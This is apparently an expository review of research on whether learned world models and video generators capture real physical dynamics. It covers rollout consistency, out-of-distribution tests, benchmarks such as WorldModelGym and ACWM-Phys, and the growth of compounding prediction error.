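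The tests used three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and keeps it there. In CartPole, it does the same by pushing a cart that the pole is attached to. In Reacher, it moves the fingertip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on each task, from either camera images or the simulator's true state, with four training runs for each combination. To cover a wide range of states, they tested the models on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task, using smoothly varying random actions with occasional energetic bursts.

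### High scores with inaccurate rollouts

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often earned high rewards from images even though their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. On CartPole, TD-MPC2's consistency at ten steps was 97.4% when it received the true state but only 29.6% when it received images, and it still solved the task from images.

LeWorldModel showed the opposite pattern. With image inputs, its consistency on CartPole was 96.7% at ten steps, but its reward was 151, compared with 757 for the version that received the true state. LeWorldModel has no policy or value network, so it has to plan the whole swing-up by rolling out its own predictions. The swing-up takes more than 30 steps, so ten accurate steps are not enough to get the pole upright.

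Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the analysis on episodes generated by each model's own controller, since random actions might be an unfair test of agents that normally act well. Consistency was the same as or lower than with random actions in every case except LeWorldModel on Reacher from images, and models could still earn high reward despite poor rollouts.

LRC can also understate how accurate a model's dynamics are. In a separate experiment, they replaced the learned model with the true CartPole simulator and added noise only to the encoder. Consistency collapsed even though the dynamics were exact, and the reward could stay high. When they converted the rollouts into physical units instead, the image-based models looked somewhat better, but the models' ranking did not change.

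To find out which parts of TD-MPC2 produced its score, one study removed the reward, value and policy networks and planned with only the frozen dynamics model, scoring each plan by how close the predicted physical state came to the goal. The maximum score is about 1,000. With true states as input, the reduced agent matched the original, at around 900, provided it planned at least 20 to 50 steps ahead. With images as input, its score levelled off at about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step ahead was enough for a score of about 950, so even the image-based version succeeded. Part of the shortfall on the other two tasks could come from the network that translated latent states into physical ones, but that network worked well enough for the versions with true states.

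The mismatch also appeared in a much larger TD-MPC2 agent, which had 317 million parameters and had learned 30 simulated control tasks from true states. The rank correlation between a task's reward and its consistency at 30 steps was −0.11, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relation. Most of the walking tasks had nearly the maximum reward and consistency close to zero. Thirty tasks are too few to exclude a weak positive relationship. Some bodies are also harder to predict than others, and consistency fell as the number of state variables rose.

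Reward is better evidence about a world model when the model is the only thing that varies. *ε-WM* (2026) compared eleven dynamics models on one control task in which a joint fails, with the same planner for all of them. More accurate models tended to earn more reward, with a rank correlation of 0.75. This is compatible with the result across 30 tasks, because there one agent's policy and value networks could compensate for the model's errors to a different extent on each task.

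### Missing velocities and scrambled states

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then looked for the source of the errors. Across the three tasks, they could read positions from the latent states with errors of 0 to 7% of a shuffled baseline. The errors for velocities were 3 to 22%, and were much higher for the image-based models than for the state-based ones. They retrained the image-based CartPole models with the true velocities as an additional input. In test rollouts, the models received the velocities only at the start.

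This raised TD-MPC2's consistency at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% and LeWorldModel's from 96.7% to 99.6%. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8% to 37.9%, possibly because the velocities reached only one of the two parts of the model that estimate its state. The rewards barely tracked these changes in consistency. The table shows four of the CartPole models.

| Model and input | Consistency at 10 steps | Consistency at 30 steps | Reward |
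|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one frame plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, one frame plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

Someone who saw only the rewards would rank the second model far above the fourth, although its predictions at 30 steps are almost worthless.

Another experiment gave the models CartPole's true state instead of images, after passing it through up to three layers of fixed, reversible scrambling. The scrambling lost no information, so in principle a model could undo it and predict as well as before. LeWorldModel solved the task with no scrambling or one layer but failed with two or three, and its consistency fell along with its reward. Unlike in the previous section's orbit example, where the data could not distinguish the laws, the data here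 were sufficient, but training still didn't find the right dynamics.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That fits the image-based models, but their own state-based LeWorldModel is nearly an exception on CartPole. They present the results as controlled counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all latent world models fail in this way. They tested three model families in simple, deterministic environments, which leaves open what happens in harder environments with randomness or hidden variables.

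### When must a capable agent contain a model?

On the other hand, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody gave it a world model.

Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate δ if, on every such goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

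|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent faces either-or choices. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent can commit to the door opening more than k times in ten presses, or to it opening k times or fewer. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and "k or fewer" from k = 7, and the value of k where it switches reveals the 70%. The agent never states this probability, but it needs information about it to choose well.

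For an event with a probability of one half and an optimal agent, the maximum error is 0.1 with goals of 51 steps and 0.01 with goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the optimal one, the maximum error with 51-step goals rises to 0.14. The error can be larger relative to the probability when events are rare. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, an optimal agent's maximum error with 51-step goals is 0.02, so its model could treat the transition as impossible.

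Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that competence at a narrower set of goals is enough.

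A high reward on one task, such as swinging up a pole, doesn't meet the theorem's premise, because the proof needs good choices on a whole series of goals built around each transition. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect skill at goals that must be met on the next step reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. An agent trained on one long task falls between these cases, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

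The theorem also concerns the information in the agent's policy, whereas LRC measures the network that developers call the dynamics model. As Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest, TD-MPC2 could therefore have an inaccurate dynamics model while its policy and value networks hold much of its information about the pole. The theorem also does not show that an agent uses the information to plan.

Information about transitions is not necessarily knowledge of a physical regularity either. An agent could reach every goal in the world of red and blue pucks and still have no basis for predicting how a repainted puck will move, because that world's states include no repainted pucks. Richens and colleagues make the related point that an agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals in the same environment than to adapt to changes in the environment.

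The number of goals needed depends on the environment and on what one can observe about the agent. Letcher and colleagues' method, *P-learning*, uses an agent's *Q-values*, its estimates of the future reward that follows each action in each state. It searches for the dynamics that make all those estimates consistent with each other. In a finite world without randomness, a single goal is enough if it gives every state a different value. The maze doesn't meet this condition because some of its squares are equally far from the goal. With randomness, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

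In practice, a few goals were sometimes enough to recover accurate dynamics. For an agent trained on Reacher, four were enough, all about positions. Policies trained only inside the recovered model were nearly optimal at reaching particular velocities, a kind of goal the agent had never practised. Agents that performed better also tended to yield more accurate dynamics (rank correlation 0.98). This is good evidence that training on several goals can produce reusable knowledge. But the dynamics were recovered from the agent's full table of estimates, which holds much more information than a single reward score.

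### Is usefulness the right standard?

One could object that faithfulness is too strict a requirement for a model whose purpose is to help an agent act. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the view that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* develops this into a standard for models presented as tools for robots and other acting systems. Under this standard, a model mainly needs to predict the task-relevant results of taking a given sequence of actions from a given situation.

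It arranges the evidence in eight levels. The lowest four concern whether the generated output looks real, matches recorded futures, fits the instruction and seems physically plausible. The fifth concerns whether changing the action produces the correct change in the outcome. The top three concern whether the model predicts success or reward, ranks policies correctly, and improves an agent's decisions. Good results on the lower levels should not make up for failure higher up. Before testing, developers should state a "decision contract" that names the tasks, the kind of policy, the actions, the time horizon and the intended use.

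The paper warns that the final reward mixes the model's contribution with those of the planner, the reward model and the training data. It recommends reporting the *exploitability gap*, which is the return the model predicts for a policy optimised inside it, minus the return that policy earns in reality. If a planner finds a plan that the model scores at 900 but that earns 400 in reality, the gap is 500, and the planner has found a flaw in the model. Of the roughly forty studies it surveyed that use world models for decisions, essentially none measured this gap, and only about a dozen checked whether the model ranks policies correctly.

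This is a sensible standard for someone choosing a model for a robot, but it doesn't settle whether the model has learned physics. A model that predicts success rates of 30% and 50% for two policies whose real rates are 60% and 80% still ranks them correctly, and a model that relies on colour might do the same. Grimm and colleagues show that a model can be useful for one task and wrong about almost everything else, but as the range of policies and goals grows, only the true model remains useful for all of them. Usefulness across a wide range of decisions is therefore better evidence that a model has learned physics than a high score on any one task.

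### Putting an outside policy in charge

An agent trained inside a world model can adapt to the model's mistakes, for instance by avoiding situations where the model is wrong. One remedy is to use a policy that had no part in training the model.

*WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from the AI company Reka, does this by running a frozen policy twice. In the first run, the policy sees real frames and earns an average return of R₁. In the second, its actions still take effect in the real environment, but it sees only the frames that the world model predicts, and it earns R₂. The score, *return retention*, is R₂/R₁, so a policy that earns 800 with real frames and 200 with predicted ones scores 0.25. If the environment is random, the model could predict a possible future that differs from the one that occurs, so it receives real observations at fixed intervals to catch up.

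The first version of the benchmark covered 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot manipulation tasks. The test needs only predicted frames, so it also works for video generators, which many planners cannot use. Reka has since revised the benchmark and now describes its measure as decision-based fidelity.

How much of its score a policy keeps depends on what that policy uses. A policy that watches only the ball in a game can keep its full score even if the model gets everything else wrong. The test shows whether the model preserves what one competent player needs. That is more than the agent's own reward shows, but it doesn't establish that the model has captured all the physics.

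Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, froze the world models of five Pong-playing agents and had an outside policy, trained on the real game, play inside each one. The predicted games looked consistent when the agents' own policies played, but with the outside policy, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle disappeared, and one model stopped responding properly to the player's actions.

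They then trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and had it play the real game. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Score of the original agent | Score of a new policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The gap also appeared beyond Pong. On a set of 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the original agents in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent (DIAMOND needed too much compute to include). Each result comes from a single training run per agent. The new policies could also exploit errors in a model that could no longer be corrected, so their scores depend on how exploitable the model is as well as how accurately it predicts ordinary play.

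Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model which keeps learning alongside its agent may mainly give the agent extra practice in situations close to those it has just experienced. Because new data keep correcting the model, it would never have to be a reliable simulator. To test this, they froze the models at various points and let the policies continue to learn. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus didn't decline and STORM showed no steady pattern, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gap.

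They also tried training the models to draw the ball more accurately. New policies trained inside the improved models scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five cases, but all remained far from 21. STORM, whose main fault was its poor response to actions, did not improve.

Robotics researchers similarly use fixed policies to predict which ones will work before trying them on a real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) ran each of several policies 20 times on a real robot and 50 times inside the model. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88, even though the training data came from a single play policy. The comparison models tended to predict familiar outcomes when a policy behaved in ways rare in their training data, or they produced unrealistic motion.

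A model can match the real average success rate and still be wrong about particular events. *WALL-SS* (2026) paired 600 generated rollouts with real robot trials that started from the same positions. The real robot failed in 332 trials, and the model generated a success in 45 of them (13.6%). The model overestimated success most when the robot had to insert one object into another, a step that depends on contact forces. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that models whose predicted success rates agreed well with the real ones could still be wrong about which failures occurred and when. The models also often underestimated how much a change in the scene would affect a policy that was close to failing.

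## How does the model behave outside its training conditions?

A shortcut, such as using colour in place of mass, fails only where its predictions differ from those of the physical law. Researchers usually create such cases by leaving part of the range of a physical variable out of the training data and testing the model there. The choice of what to leave out matters because a new camera angle and a new speed can both take a model out of distribution, but only the new speed changes how the object moves.

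### Building a held-out test

Suppose a model receives three frames of a ball gliding at constant speed and must predict the following frames. The ball's radius and speed vary from clip to clip. The table shows one way to divide the possible clips, where each cell covers a narrow range around its values.

| Speed | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.8 | Radius 1.1 | Radius 1.4 | Radius 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
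| 5.0 | both new | new speed | new speed | new speed | both new |
| 3.5 | new size | familiar | familiar | new combination | new size |
| 2.5 | new size | familiar | new combination | familiar | new size |
| 1.5 | new size | familiar | familiar | familiar | new size |
| 0.5 | both new | new speed | new speed | new speed | both new |

New samples come from the cells marked "familiar". If a training clip had a radius of 0.80 and a speed of 1.50, a test clip might have 0.83 and 1.46. Good predictions on these samples show that the model hasn't simply memorised its training clips, but they are the same kind of evidence as a low prediction error on fresh recordings.

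New combinations pair a size and a speed that each appear in training, but never together. Of the two in the table, the corner cell (large, fast balls) is harder because it has training clips on only two sides. Training clips surround the middle cell, so a model can succeed there by averaging what happens in the neighbouring cells. The middle cell lies inside the *convex hull* of the training data, the region that a rubber band stretched around all the training points would enclose, and the corner cell lies outside it.

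The outer cells of the grid contain sizes or speeds outside the training range. A model that has learned that the ball covers the same distance in every frame passes in every cell, because that rule holds at any size and speed. A model that copies the speed of the most similar training clip passes in the cells inside that range and fails in the top and bottom rows, where the speeds are outside it. For a ball at speed 5, it would predict a speed of about 3.5, and after two seconds the predicted ball would be 3 units behind the real one.

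In a fair test, the input must also reveal the new value, as three frames do for a ball's speed. The score should measure the physical quantity, so the tester can locate the ball in each generated frame and calculate its speed. Doing the same with the true video shows how much error the measurement adds. A frozen first frame is again a useful baseline, because the held-out clips may be harder or easier to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. The same physical laws must apply in the training and test clips. If the fast balls met air resistance that the slow ones did not, the model would need a law that was absent from the training data.

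### Changes of appearance and changes of physics

Robot models often get credit for generalising because they work in unfamiliar scenes. In *Learning Transferable Dynamics Priors from Action to World Modeling*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained A2World on about 2.1 million robot trajectories to predict video from a starting frame and a sequence of actions. They ran it on images from two other robot datasets, whose scenes and camera setups were not in its training data. The predicted videos stayed coherent, which the researchers take as a sign that the model has learned dynamics that transfer.

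This evidence consists of example rollouts without measurements, and even a full set of measurements would not show whether the model has learned physics. When a gripper closes on a cup and lifts in a new kitchen, the cup rises with it, as in the old kitchen. A model that has learned only that objects move with a closed gripper would predict this correctly, but it would also predict that a cup too heavy for the robot to lift rises.

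Huang and colleagues tested policies on simulation tasks with changes to background, camera, language instructions, lighting, layout, starting position and noise. A policy built from A2World succeeded 88.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for one that started from a general video model. This is good evidence of robustness, but none of the changes was to an object's mass or friction.

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of change on one model. They further trained Open-Sora, a general video generator, on simulated clips of falling objects, then measured the average distance between each object's generated and true positions. The error was 0.036 on 30 clips with familiar objects and backgrounds and 0.028 on 30 clips with unfamiliar ones, so new appearances did not make the predictions worse. The predictions did get worse when objects fell from heights,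 or at distances from the camera, outside the training range.

The height of a fall and its distance from the camera both change the motion that the model has to draw. A fall from 2 m takes 0.64 seconds, twice as long as a fall from 0.5 m. An object 4 m from the camera falls through half as many pixels as one 2 m away in the same time. A model that has learned what a typical fall looks like in pixels per frame can draw almost any object falling if the height and distance are typical.

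A model can also fail when the appearance of a scene changes but the physics stays the same. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested planners on Push-T, the block-pushing task described earlier. LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of trials with the original appearance, 12% when the pusher had a new colour and 6% when the background did. The encoder may have turned the new colours into latent states that the dynamics model never received in training, so these failures don't prove that the dynamics model is wrong about pushing. An appearance test therefore gives little evidence about whether a model has learned the physics, whether the model passes or fails.

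Unfamiliar positions alone can lower a model's success rate. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) tested DINO-WM, a world model that uses a pretrained image encoder, on the same task. DINO-WM succeeded 94% of the time on expert demonstrations, but only 12% of the time when the goals came from a random policy's trajectories. The scene's appearance and physics were the same in both cases. Before attributing a drop to a change in mass or colour, testers therefore have to check that the test positions are familiar to the model.

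### A ball faster than any in training

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, ran the grid test on a large scale. Their 2D simulator produces clips of three kinds of event:

- In *uniform motion*, one ball crosses the scene at constant speed.
- In a *collision*, two balls of different sizes move towards each other and bounce off without losing energy.
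- In a *parabola*, a ball with some horizontal speed falls under gravity.

All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. Each clip has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. The model receives the first three, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generates the rest.

Kang and colleagues trained video generators with 22 to 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips of simulated balls. The balls in the training clips had radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. The tests outside this range used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, or both. The researchers compared the balls' speeds in the generated videos with their speeds in the simulator.

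Larger models and more data consistently reduced the error inside the training range. On uniform motion, it fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the largest model with the most. Outside the range, that largest model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as high. For the other two events, errors were also at least roughly ten times as high outside the range.

Scaling up did not reliably reduce errors outside the training range. The medium-sized model's error on uniform motion was 0.433 with 30,000 training clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A larger model, with 456 million parameters, did no better. For collisions, Kang and colleagues also supplied the starting conditions as numbers or as a written description. Neither helped inside the range, and outside it the numbers raised the errors slightly and the descriptions raised them a lot.

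The table compares errors on uniform motion. The first row is the measuring tool's error on the true videos, which no model could be expected to beat.

| Source of the video | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 90-million-parameter model, from scratch | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| 310-million-parameter model, from scratch | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, pretrained and then fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

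These averages include clips in which only the ball's radius was new. For comparison, a model that copied the nearest training speed would miss by 0.5 for a ball at speed 4.5 and by 2 for a ball at speed 6.

The models did not learn the simple rule for uniform motion from 3 million clips, and more clips from the same range could not have forced them to. "The ball keeps its speed" and "the ball keeps its speed, up to a maximum of 4" give identical predictions for every training clip, just as the two force laws discussed earlier gave identical orbits. Only a preference for the simpler rule would favour the right one, and training did not give these models that preference.

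The models did much better in gaps that the training data surrounded. Kang and colleagues trained some models on uniform motion only at speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4. When a test ball moved at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two training ranges. As the researchers narrowed the gap, the models began to predict most of the missing speeds correctly. The result was similar for collisions when the researchers removed square patches from the grid of the two balls' starting speeds. The error stayed low in patches inside the convex hull of the training data and was large in patches outside it.

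### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues tested combinations in richer scenes with PHYRE, a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which makes 70 possible sets. They reserved 10 sets for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips for each set. Because the objects were too irregular for automatic speed measurements, ten people judged whether each generated video obeyed physical laws.

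When the model was trained on six sets, the judges marked 67% of its videos of unseen sets as abnormal. This fell to 18% with 30 training sets and 10% with 60. For sets seen in training, the rate stayed at 2 or 3%. When a smaller model was trained on 60 sets, 24% of its videos of unseen sets were abnormal, so increasing the model's size also helped.

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations rather than just the amount of data. That is plausible, but in this experiment the number of clips rose tenfold along with the number of sets, so the results don't separate the effects of variety and quantity. The judges also went by their first impressions, and a video can look right while its speeds are wrong.

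Some simpler combinations worked well. One model trained on clips of a moving square beside a still ball, and of a ball bouncing off a wall beside a still square. It correctly generated both objects moving at once. In another experiment, the training clips of bounces contained no red ball, and in the generated video a red ball sometimes vanished after a collision. Kang and colleagues suggest the model was imitating the bounces it had seen in training.

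Chains of events may be harder for models than events governed by a single law. *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, compared clips governed by one physical law with clips governed by several in turn, and the models generally did worse when there were several. The position and velocity at the end of one phase are the starting conditions for the next, and the models often failed to carry them over.

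### Copying the nearest clip

The vanishing ball suggests that the models match each new scene to similar training clips and imitate them. Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalisation and tested it more directly. They trained two models on uniform motion at speeds between 2.5 and 4, then showed them slower balls. The model trained only on balls moving from left to right tended to speed the slow balls up. The other model, which had also trained on mirrored clips of balls moving from right to left, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction immediately after the three given frames. Mirroring is a standard way to add variety to a dataset, but here it gave the model misleading examples to imitate.

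They then examined which features determine the match. In each experiment, two features always went together in training, and the test clips broke the pairing. These are three of the six experiments.

| Training clips | Test clips | What the models generated |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls and blue squares | Blue balls and red squares | Blue balls became squares and red squares became balls, in all 1,400 tests |
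| Small red balls and large blue balls | Large red balls and small blue balls | Colour stayed the same and size changed, in all 202 tests |
| Slow red balls and fast blue balls | Fast red balls and slow blue balls | Colour stayed the same and speed changed |

The models preserved colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last. The bottom row resembles the repainted pucks in a trained network, since colour determines how fast an object moves even though the first three frames show its actual speed. When the researchers repeated the colour experiments with only red balls, the predictions were accurate, so the conflict with colour had caused the drift.

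The strength of the effect depended on the test. The first two rows of the table use sharply separated categories. When ball size varied continuously instead, models trained on small red and large blue balls changed the size only slightly, but the drift in speed remained large. When size and speed conflicted, models usually kept both.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how much each change would alter the image. Recolouring a ball changes all of its pixels, while turning it into the smallest square that contains it adds an area only 27% as large as the ball. To test this, they ran a variant with a blue ball and a red ring, where turning the ring into a ball alters many more pixels because it fills the hole. In this variant the model no longer always preserved colour, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. If this explanation is right, the shortcut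 comes from the same feature of the training signal that lets a misplaced ball score well on pixel error.

### Do the results hold for larger and better-trained models?

Kang and colleagues trained small models only on plain 2D shapes, so that they could rule out clips in a large pretraining dataset as the source of any success. This leaves open whether a model with broader training would do better. When they fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion on uniform motion, the results were worse both inside and outside the training range. They attribute this to the large difference between internet videos and their simple scenes, so the experiment is only a weak test of pretraining.

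Li and colleagues found that pretraining greatly helped Open-Sora model falling objects. A version that started from random weights did not match the pretrained one after the same training on simulated drops. The pretrained model still did worse at new heights and distances, which supports Kang and colleagues' main result using more realistic scenes than theirs.

*What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) offers a partial solution. It tests an Open-Sora model on higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and altered friction. After learning from example videos alone, the model did much worse under these conditions than under its training conditions, and its acceleration error nearly doubled. Further training that rewarded constant acceleration and consistent mass reduced the errors on every measure. This fits the argument about the speed limit of 4. The example videos were consistent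 with both the true law and others that agree with it in the training range, but the reward favoured motion that follows Newton's laws. A developer has to know the law already to use this method, so its success doesn't show that a model can discover a law from video.

### When the model also receives the actions

The models discussed so far received no actions as input, unlike the world models that robots use for planning. In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated environments to test models that predict video from a first frame and a sequence of actions. For each environment, they trained a separate 200-million-parameter model from scratch and changed a chosen condition between training and testing.

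The table shows their motion-weighted pixel error, multiplied by 1,000. This measure gives more weight to pixels that change during the true video, which reduces the influence of a static background. The last column is the error outside the training range divided by the error inside it.

| Environment | What changes in the test | Inside | Outside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push Cube | Number or position of cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 | 0.7 |
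| Stack Cube | Direction in which the target lies | 10.93 | 13.40 | 1.2 |
| Push Rope | Rope length, from 2.0–2.8 m to 3.1 m | 2.61 | 12.86 | 4.9 |
| Cloth Move | Cloth size | 63.68 | 93.67 | 1.5 |
| Push Sand | Amount or layout of sand | 6.22 | 15.54 | 2.5 |
| Pour Water | Amount of water | 11.81 | 14.21 | 1.2 |
| Robot Arm | Wider range of joint movements | 13.45 | 53.80 | 4.0 |
| Reacher | Goals in unfamiliar corners | 5.63 | 8.89 | 1.6 |

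(The paper's main text describes the change in Push Sand as more sand, while one part of its appendix describes it as a new starting layout.)

Xue and colleagues conclude that the drop depends on the complexity of the task as well as the type of physics. Their models performed well on simple, low-dimensional movements and poorly on a seven-jointed arm. The rope is an exception, since its pusher moves in only two dimensions but a modest increase in the rope's length made the error almost five times as large.

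The models also broke conservation rules that hold at any scale. Some of the water disappeared during pouring, piles of sand shrank, and cubes occasionally vanished. These failures are more informative than the averages, because a model that had learned that matter persists would not need to have seen a particular amount of water in training to conserve it.

The Push Cube result shows why a test needs a baseline. The motion-weighted error was lower outside the training range, while the ordinary pixel error hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that the test scenes were easier to draw. In a version of Cloth Move with two independently controlled arms, the ordinary pixel error was lower outside the range (6.9) than inside it (12.9).

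Larger models helped more outside the training range than inside it, which qualifies Kang and colleagues' finding. On Robot Arm, increasing the model from 200 million to 800 million parameters reduced the ordinary pixel error by 19% inside the range and by 32% outside it. Xue and colleagues suggest that larger models capture more of the physical structure, but the improvement might instead come from drawing unfamiliar arm positions better. The largest model's error was still almost four times as high outside the range as inside. The shift from the training conditions was also milder than in Kang and colleagues' tests, and the action inputs specified how the joints moved.

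### When familiar outcomes override the evidence

A test condition can be rare in training rather than absent, and the model may then predict the common outcome even when its input indicates the rare one. The TailWorld benchmark, in which a demonstration video shows the current collision rule, measures this by varying how often each rule appears in training. Xiao and colleagues gave rare rules 5% of the training samples and made common rules one, four or sixteen times as frequent.

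Some preference for the common rule is reasonable. If one rule is sixteen times as common as another and the demonstration is twice as likely under the rare rule, the odds still favour the common rule 8 to 1. But if the demonstration is 1,000 times as likely under the rare rule, the odds favour the rare rule by about 62 to 1, and a model that still predicts the common outcome gives the demonstration too little weight.

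Xiao and colleagues illustrate an example in which a learned simulator called MaNGO received a demonstration of a rare rule. Its predicted path after the collision was closer to the path under the common rule than to the true one. Across the 2D tests, MaNGO's average position error was 0.18 m, compared with 0.09 m for RIFT, their proposed method. RIFT gives each candidate rule a penalty for how badly it explains the demonstration and subtracts a bonus for how often the rule appeared in training. The user can set the size of the bonus, from none at a setting of 0 to a setting of 1, where a rule sixteen times as common as another gets a bonus that is larger by ln 16, or about 2.8.

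Average errors don't separate bias from ordinary inaccuracy, so the comparison with two possible futures matters. Two large pretrained video models, Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Wan2.2, had errors of 0.44 m and 0.47 m, but Xiao and colleagues did not fine-tune them for these scenes, so they could have failed for many reasons besides a preference for common rules.

Large video generators show the same tendency when they continue real footage. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of accidents and mistakes, such as a child starting to stumble while running along a pavement. People marked the moment in each clip when the accident became unavoidable, and the generators continued the clip from there. Without further guidance, the generators tended to replace the accident with a routine outcome.

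The continuations came closer to the real accidents when the generators also received a text description of what was about to happen. A language model had written the description after watching only the same opening footage, so the warning signs were visible in the frames. But following a written description of a fall is easier than predicting one, so the improvement doesn't show that the generators could have used those signs themselves. Nobody outside the companies that train such models knows exactly what their training data contain, so Peddi and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" to mean a departure from everyday routine, not a condition known to be missing from training.

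## What do long predictions reveal?

Researchers can also test a model under familiar conditions by having it predict much further ahead. In such a rollout, the model predicts each step from its own earlier outputs, so an error too small to notice in one step can become obvious after fifty. But long rollouts can mislead, because some physical systems magnify even a good model's small errors, while others settle into a state that almost any model would predict.

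### How small errors grow

Let δ be the largest error a model makes in a single step, and let L be the most that the dynamics stretch a small difference between two states in one step. If L is 1.1, two states that differ by 0.01 can differ by 0.011 one step later. In each step of a rollout, the dynamics multiply the existing error by at most L and the model adds a new error of at most δ. With δ = 0.001 and L = 1.1, the error is at most 0.001 after one step, 0.0021 after two and 0.00331 after three. After H steps from a correct start,

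error ≤ δ × (Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1),

or δ × H when L is exactly 1. The table gives this limit for δ = 0.001.

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0065 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

When L is above 1, a large gain in one-step accuracy adds relatively few steps before a model reaches a given error limit. With L = 1.1, a model that is a hundred times as accurate in one step reaches the same limit of 1.16 after 98 steps instead of 50.

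Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random systems and lets L be the stretch factor of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller. Errors often partly cancel, so a rollout's actual error may stay well below the bound. But the bound assumes that the one-step error stays below δ in every state the rollout visits. Developers usually measure one-step error on real states, and a rollout that has drifted may reach states unlike any in the training data, where the error is larger.

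The model's own stretch factor depends on how developers train it. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a world model of a four-legged robot. The model predicts 45 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, 50 times a second. Some copies learned to predict each step from the true previous state, while others learned from their own eight-step rollouts. The table shows the error of the copies trained on true states divided by the error of those trained on rollouts.

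| Steps predicted | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

A developer who checked only one step ahead would have chosen the wrong training method. Singh also ran pairs of rollouts from almost identical states and measured how fast they separated. Models trained to predict one or two steps ahead amplified the initial difference, while those trained on eight or more of their own predicted steps reduced it.

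But a simulator that damps errors can still be wrong. Of 17 simulators that did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 did not amplify errors. Training on rollouts only reduces compounding error. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists several remedies and concludes that none eliminates it.

### How much of the growth belongs to the system?

A pencil balanced on its tip falls left or right depending on a tilt too small to see, so no model could predict from a camera image which way it will fall. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) found that the system's own dynamics affected long-range error more than the choice of model or training method. They trained one-step models on simple simulated systems with adjustable stability. The error soon levelled off in stable systems, but predictions quickly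 got worse as the systems approached instability.

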